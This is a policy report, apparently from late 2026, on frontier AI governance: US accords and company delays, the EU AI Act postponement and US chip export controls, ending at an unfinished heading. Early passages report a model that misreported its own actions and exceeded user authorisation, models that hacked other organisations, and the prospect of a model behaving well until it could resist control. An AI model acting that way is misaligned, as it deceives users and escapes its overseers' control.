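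On September 29 the White House produced a much weaker agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes no commitment to slow down. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed it with Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding. But it has no penalties and does not specify who would choose the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes.

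The day before, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, after its tests found that Astra misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and exceeded what users had authorised it to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Under Sanders's bill, that deception might have counted as a banned precursor trait. OpenAI also paused training of its most promising models, though not of Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Despite cancelling the release, OpenAI planned to keep using Astra as a base for further training and new models.

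Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, in Amodei's second essay. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not finished. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

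Anthropic has pledged not to use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable, except safety research, during the first 14 days after training it. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an expert agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

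### How much the delays amount to

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that humans would lose control after six more generations of self-improving models. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Both figures overstate the delay, because researchers can keep improving AI with older models during each wait. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

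The six-week delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic lost six weeks of progress every year, it would still be improving nearly 1.8 times as fast as before. Amodei replies that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair way to judge how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, but a poor way to judge how much safer it makes the public.

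Outsiders can do little to check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's embedded staff could provide a better check, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

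Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay to close at $106.45, above the $83 at which it had sold them to the public less than two weeks earlier. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, because funds that follow the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, including two released on November 9. The rise is therefore poor evidence about how investors would react to a compulsory pause with no end date.

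Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that strict rules would protect the largest laboratories, because they can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). His worry is reasonable for audits and approvals, which cost a newcomer proportionally more. It applies less to the waiting period, which would delay the company with the best model while others caught up.

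A voluntary wait also lets competitors catch up, which limits how long one company can wait alone. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days, it could lose most of its lead to a competitor that had not promised to wait. A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies by making them all wait.

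### Would accidents or lost jobs produce a ban?

If neither Congress nor the companies will stop frontier development under present conditions, a shock might change that. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue in "AI Survival Stories" (2025) that an accident might persuade the public to support a ban. Successful safety work could prevent the small accidents that would have warned people about a larger danger, so they suggest that campaigners might do better to let accidents happen and use them to press for a ban.

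Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that it is probably wrong to allow serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could explain away a small accident as a technical fault, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous model might also give no warning, behaving well until it was powerful enough to resist control.

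The events of 2026 provide a partial test. Between July 21 and September 18, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. So there were warnings, at least of this milder kind, and they led to a bill that has not passed, an accord without penalties, and voluntary delays by the companies. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing, much as Sterri and Skjelbred predicted. But nobody was hurt, and the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage. An accident that killed people or shut down a bank might have a much larger effect.

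Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if AI destroyed many jobs quickly, unions and threatened businesses could organise across borders and demand an international ban on frontier research. The losses would have to be sudden, because when jobs disappear gradually, some workers find new ones, others may blame themselves for not retraining, and governments offer concessions. They therefore suggest that campaigners might support faster automation for a while and oppose policies that soften its impact, such as taxes on AI or a basic income.

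They concede that this is ethically dubious, but consider it better than exploiting accidents because society already lets firms replace workers with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make war more likely, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Campaigners would have to split into one group that sped up automation and another that organised its victims. The plan, which was published in a journal, might also fail if the public found out about it.

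So far the evidence is against this route, because AI has affected young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Sterri and Skjelbred expect such gradual losses to prevent a movement from forming. Dangerous models might also arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred respond that widespread automation should come first, because investors will fund more powerful models only if earlier ones make money. But a company can earn that money from programmers and office workers who keep their jobs, and it can use its best models to speed up its own research long before most employers have adopted them.

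Even a successful workers' movement might not ask for a ban on frontier research, because that would leave in use the models that had already replaced workers. Workers who had lost jobs to those models would have more reason to demand that employers stop using them. Sterri and Skjelbred think a ban on use would be short-lived and would not stop dangerous research. It would also cost more than a research ban, since firms that had replaced their staff would by then depend on the models.

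## The European Union postpones part of its AI Act

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, but the European Union (EU) has had a broad AI law, the AI Act, since August 1, 2024. Its duties were to begin in stages over three years. In July 2026, six days before the largest set of duties was due to begin, the EU postponed that set by 16 months. The same amendment banned AI systems that make fake nude images of real people.

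### What the Act forbids and requires

Most of the AI Act's rules concern what people do with AI. The Act does not limit how capable a model can be or how much compute a developer can use to train it. It forbids a few practices outright, including social scoring, manipulative AI tools and some uses of facial recognition. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*.

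High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists eight areas of use, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control, so software that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. Other systems are high-risk because they keep a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, safe.

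The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

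The table shows when each duty was first due and when it now applies. The current dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
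| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale; unchanged for new ones |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on fake nudes and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

### The missing standards

The easiest way for a developer to comply is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU recognises. Regulators then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the developer has to work out what a requirement such as "human oversight" involves, and the regulator may disagree.

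In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two European standards bodies to write these specifications by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

The Commission also missed its February 2, 2026, deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and published a draft in May. Member states were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. They were still setting up these authorities in October, according to Andres Ojaver, an Estonian legal consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

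### The campaign for delay

On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Siemens, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Euronews (2025) reported that they wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Most of the earlier lobbying against the Act had come from American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The American government had also attacked the EU's rules, which Vice President JD Vance called "excessive".

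The executives argued that complex rules would hold back European AI developers and stop other industries from using AI "at the scale required by global competition", as quoted in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They feared falling behind, but did not say that their companies already depended on AI and would suffer if they lost it. They also promised that a delay would send investors "a strong signal", according to Silicon Canals. This was an open appeal to the concern about investment that gives business its structural power.

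The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. His reply was firmer than the Commission's real position. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reports that in June, before the letter, the Commission had said it was open to a pause if compliance tools were late.

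On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. The Commission estimated that the proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, less than €1 per person in the EU. It did no impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. But it still had to choose the length of the delay, and a longer delay leaves job applicants and benefit claimants without the Act's protections for longer.

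### How Parliament and the member states voted

In March 2026 the European Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its members replaced the Commission's flexible start date with fixed dates so that companies could plan, and they added the ban on fake nudes, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on May 7.

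Parliament gave its final approval on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Three right-wing groups accounted for 135 of the abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). All three thought the law did too little to simplify the rules, so counting abstentions as opposition would overstate how many members wanted to keep the original dates. The Left, a socialist group, cast 31 of the 57 votes against.

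Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and The Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but both welcomed the new ban. Of the 46 Greens who voted, 35 supported the package. The ban probably made it easier for them to accept a delay they disliked.

When the member states adopted the law on June 29, Belgium stated for the record that the ban was a condition of its support. It also regretted the extra time for marking AI-generated content, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission had wanted to give companies until February 2027 to add those marks, but lawmakers moved the deadline up to December 2026, EUbusiness reports.

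### The ban on nudification apps

In early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs. According to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into X. Parliament wrote its ban soon afterwards.

Since December 2, 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use AI to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to apps designed for these purposes and to general image generators that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), still allows developers to build models that are technically capable of producing it. A large company can therefore comply by adding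 filters to its product and keep selling it, so compliance is inexpensive for everyone except the makers of nudification apps.

On the first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). App stores are a sensible place to start, since a few companies control what most people can install on their phones. Controlling app stores does much less to stop someone who runs a downloaded image model at home, or who reaches a foreign website through a VPN, as some Italians tried to do when ChatGPT was blocked. The ban is only days old, so nobody yet knows how much of the activity it will stop.

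### Economic pressure or unfinished paperwork?

One explanation of the EU's choices is that economic pressure weakens broad rules, while narrow bans survive because few people will defend the practices they forbid. Another is that the EU delayed the duties only because the standards were not ready. The two members who steered the law through Parliament disagreed along similar lines. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, spoke of "pressing the pause button" so that technology companies would build and stay in Europe. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the aim was legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

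The order of events favours the administrative explanation. The standards bodies had missed their first deadline before the executives wrote their letter, and the Commission had already linked a pause to missing tools. The companies also got less than they asked for: a delay of 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 months for regulated products and none for general-purpose models.

But the same law also made permanent changes, which missing standards cannot explain. Lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's direct reach, although the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, which will leave fewer products in the high-risk category. They also weakened a duty, in force since February 2025, for companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now need only take steps to help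 staff learn about it. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the member states, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Neither explanation fits the general-purpose duties well. No harmonised standards exist for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, yet it let the duties go ahead and relied on a voluntary code of practice. Officials could perhaps have found a similar stopgap for high-risk systems. But the general-purpose duties are broad, and they survived even though the executives had asked for a pause in them too. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The amendment even widened the office's powers, giving it sole charge of many systems that companies build on their own models.

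Economic pressure could still explain why the high-risk duties were delayed and the general-purpose duties were not, if it depended on who bore the costs. General-purpose duties fall on a small number of developers, several of them American. High-risk duties fall on banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers across Europe, which have more influence over European governments. Timing may also have mattered, because the general-purpose duties had already begun when the Commission proposed the delay. However, the staff-training duty was weakened after it had begun, which suggests that being in force does not by itself protect a rule.

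The nudification ban took effect even though the Commission's guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027. The comparison somewhat understates the case for the administrative explanation, because a company can obey a ban by not offering a product, while the developer of a hiring system has to know which tests it must pass. Still, it suggests that lawmakers will tolerate some uncertainty when they want a rule badly enough.

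Both explanations are probably partly right. Companies could have complied without the missing standards, so their absence mattered mainly because it made compliance more expensive. Lawmakers wrote in the amendment that keeping the original date was not justified given the extra cost. Officials created that cost by being late, and worry about competitiveness probably made governments less willing to impose it.

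Better evidence should come in 2027. If the standards are ready, the administrative explanation will look much stronger if the duties start on time and authorities enforce them, and weak if lawmakers postpone the duties again. A second delay because of missing standards would be weak evidence either way. The Commission's internal records from July to November 2025 could also show whether officials changed course because of the standards or because of the companies.

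### A postponement is not a repeal

The high-risk duties are still law and will begin in December 2027 unless the EU acts again. This gives the restriction an advantage over the American bills, because its opponents must assemble a majority to change it. They did so in 2026, but it took more than seven months and they finished only just in time.

The delay will still have some lasting effects. A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption and gives developers a reason to launch early. The exemption may matter less for software that changes often than for a machine whose design stays the same for years.

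By Kydland and Prescott's argument, companies may also expect another postponement after seeing this one. Those that put off preparing would find the duties more expensive to meet in 2027 and would have a stronger case for delay. By then more employers and public agencies will probably use the systems these duties cover, so the EU may face more use dependence than it would have in 2026.

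## American controls on AI chip exports to China

The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are a longer test of whether a restriction can survive commercial pressure than the European Union's duties, which the EU postponed before they began. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has lobbied hard to keep selling in China, and its Chinese customers have good reason to evade the rules. The US government has tightened and loosened the controls several times, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to tightening them again.

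### Where the choke points are

Only a few companies can carry out each stage of making an advanced AI chip. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design most of the chips that companies can buy. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. It needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory.

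The United States limits China's supply of AI chips by restricting exports of finished chips and of the machines and memory China needs to make its own. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total.

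Memory is currently Huawei's tightest constraint. If it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Lithography is a longer-term problem. Without the best machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei has partly escaped these limits with foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, which it had stockpiled or smuggled.

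### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, in October 2022, limited a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips, left their arithmetic almost unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year. The Commerce Department banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200 but moved data to and from memory quickly, making it good for inference. China bought roughly 1.5 million of them.

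The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the fastest chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 added | Tighter |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" creates a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
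| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of revenue going to the government | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales allowed to approved customers, for a 25% fee | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last days, and companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government's 15% share of H20 revenue came from a deal that AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) calls unusual. The deal gave the government a financial interest in approving exports that it was supposed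 to judge on security grounds.

The H200 decision loosened the controls more than any other. Its conditions included outside review and a limit tied to Nvidia's sales to American customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so if most of the chips were H200s, the licences covered roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year.

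Yet none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 to China. Beijing may have been part of the reason, since it had restricted imports of the H20 in 2025 after Washington allowed sales to resume. The American government gave way to commercial pressure, but this concession seems to have supplied China with few chips or none.

### How many chips smugglers moved

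Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Using this and other evidence, CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

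Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips were smuggled into China in two ways. One starts with chips reportedly diverted from lawful supply chains, discounts doubtful allegations, and adds an allowance for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells. Combining them gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because investigators and journalists might have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling.

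ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both estimates borrow from the CNAS model, so their similarity is weaker evidence than if they were independent. A single indictment also raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

That March 2026 indictment charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two others with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers. They allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The indictment did not name Super Micro itself (FDD, 2026). In a much smaller case, a plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

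The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and without them Epoch's total would be about two-fifths smaller.

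Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Differences in how the two countries keep records could explain some of the gap, but probably not $3 billion of it.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining was easier to enforce than the American chip controls because Chinese officials could cut off power to miners in their own country. American officials have to follow a chip through several foreign companies to a country where selling it is legal. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries, despite arrests.

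### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often use restricted chips legally by renting them in other countries. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that renting gave China more computing power than any other source:

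| Source of China's computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain, because cloud companies do not reveal how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. That doubt seems overstated, because chips training a model mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers in Malaysia brought their data there by plane.

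The Commerce Department had held that remote use of a computer is not an export, so its new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, controls the chips themselves. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A frontier training run may need more than ten times as many.

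A data centre that already has the chips must also get a licence before it starts serving such customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Those that don't may lose access to future chips, a serious threat to a business that must keep buying them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social networks. It also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

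A Chinese developer might still rent computing power through a front company or use small amounts at several unconnected sites. But the rule should make it much harder to openly rent the single large cluster that frontier training requires.

### What happened to Chinese AI

Since 2022, about 72% of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so the controls did not cause all of this difference. But China is short of chips. Huawei's large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

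This gap has hurt Chinese models less than its size would suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could write the same attack code that Fable 5 had produced before the American government ordered restrictions on Fable 5. This comparison covers only one task, but it shows that a developer with fewer chips could match an American model at something officials considered dangerous.

Gaps in the early rules helped Chinese developers. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported training its 2024 model V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. DeepSeek also used the chips unusually efficiently. Even so, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His comment is evidence that the controls were slowing at least one leading developer, despite the quality of its models.

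Chinese developers may also have saved computing power through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer can thereby reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work that produced them. The technique is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

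In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A year earlier, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek said in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though web pages in its training data contained some.

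How much distillation helped is unclear. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which seems too few to explain the overall quality of its models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, which could matter much more. Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important, since a developer that copies a model this way still needs chips to train its own. That is true, but distillation also lets a country get more out of each chip, and export officials cannot stop it at a border.

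### Should the United States sell more?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese customers would not accept deliberately weakened chips. Supporters of sales add that customers who build on American chips tend to adopt American software, which makes it hard for them to switch later. They argue that selling chips keeps China dependent and denies Huawei the income it needs to improve. The Trump administration similarly defended the H200 sales, saying that licence conditions could protect security without giving up the market.

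In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and marketing them as free of American restrictions. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

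Critics reply that the controls on manufacturing equipment prevent Huawei from making enough chips to replace Nvidia's, however much it earns. IFP, an American research organisation, adds that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips anyway, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads more than 2,000 Chinese companies working towards more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

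The critics have the better case on dependence. Beijing restricted H20 imports just when Washington was willing to sell, which suggests Beijing would give up useful chips to avoid relying on the United States. The satellite precedent is less persuasive because China can't yet make advanced chips in large numbers. Huawei's recent growth relied partly on foreign memory, which Epoch expects it to run out of this year. Nvidia's argument would become much stronger if China learned to make its own lithography machines and memory at scale.

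It is harder to show that the government put revenue ahead of security. The revenue-sharing deals gave it an incentive to do so, and the buyers or server assemblers approved for the H200 included firms tied to suppliers of China's military. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House also got Congress to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, and Senator Jim Banks, its Republican sponsor, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. But Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, out of China, even though Nvidia would have profited from those sales too. In August 2025, however, he said he might allow a scaled-down version.

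### The Nvidia affair and the defence bill

On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on November 12. China denies the spying allegation, and the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

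Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to bring him back, which it did on November 23. Trump sees AI as an engine of the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so dependence on AI investment may have been one reason he intervened. That dependence did not stop his administration from tightening the controls. Officials released the rule on rented chips four days after the resignation and put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist the day Huang returned.

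The affair also drew attention to enforcement of the rules. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before Huang said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of chips to China. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China but denied that the company had knowingly helped them.

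Congress had been working on tougher controls well before the scandal. A House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to put that bill and two others into the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three now have a good chance of becoming law:

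- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.
- The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, then extend American controls to foreign suppliers.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventories.

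The industry had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud customers to use its software that can track where chips are. The company's change of position suggests that the earlier objection came at least partly from unwillingness to track chips.

### Why the controls have lasted

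Commercial pressure has led to several concessions but has not ended the controls. They have lasted partly because most of the harm falls outside the United States. Chinese companies lose access to chips, which leaves American companies with less competition for a scarce product. Nvidia loses sales, but it can sell advanced chips elsewhere, and it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced ones in China in the three months to October. Rivalry with China also gives both Republicans and Democrats a reason to support the controls. None of this would help a government trying to take AI away from its own companies and workers.

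The controls have also lasted because they can be loosened and still do some good. Washington once allowed China only the H20. After Nvidia had moved on to better chips, Washington approved the H200, which does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20. Loosening the controls this way can still keep China behind if American chips improve quickly enough. It would not work for a limit meant to keep every country's AI below a fixed level of capability, because each concession would bring AI closer to that level.

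## Proposals for an international halt to superintelligence

The chip controls slow China but don't limit what American companies can build. People who think superintelligence would endanger everyone want both countries to stop trying to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a draft treaty to do this. Its four authors, including Peter Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

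They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The treaty would therefore start with the United States and China, and the two would press every other country to join.

### What the draft treaty would ban

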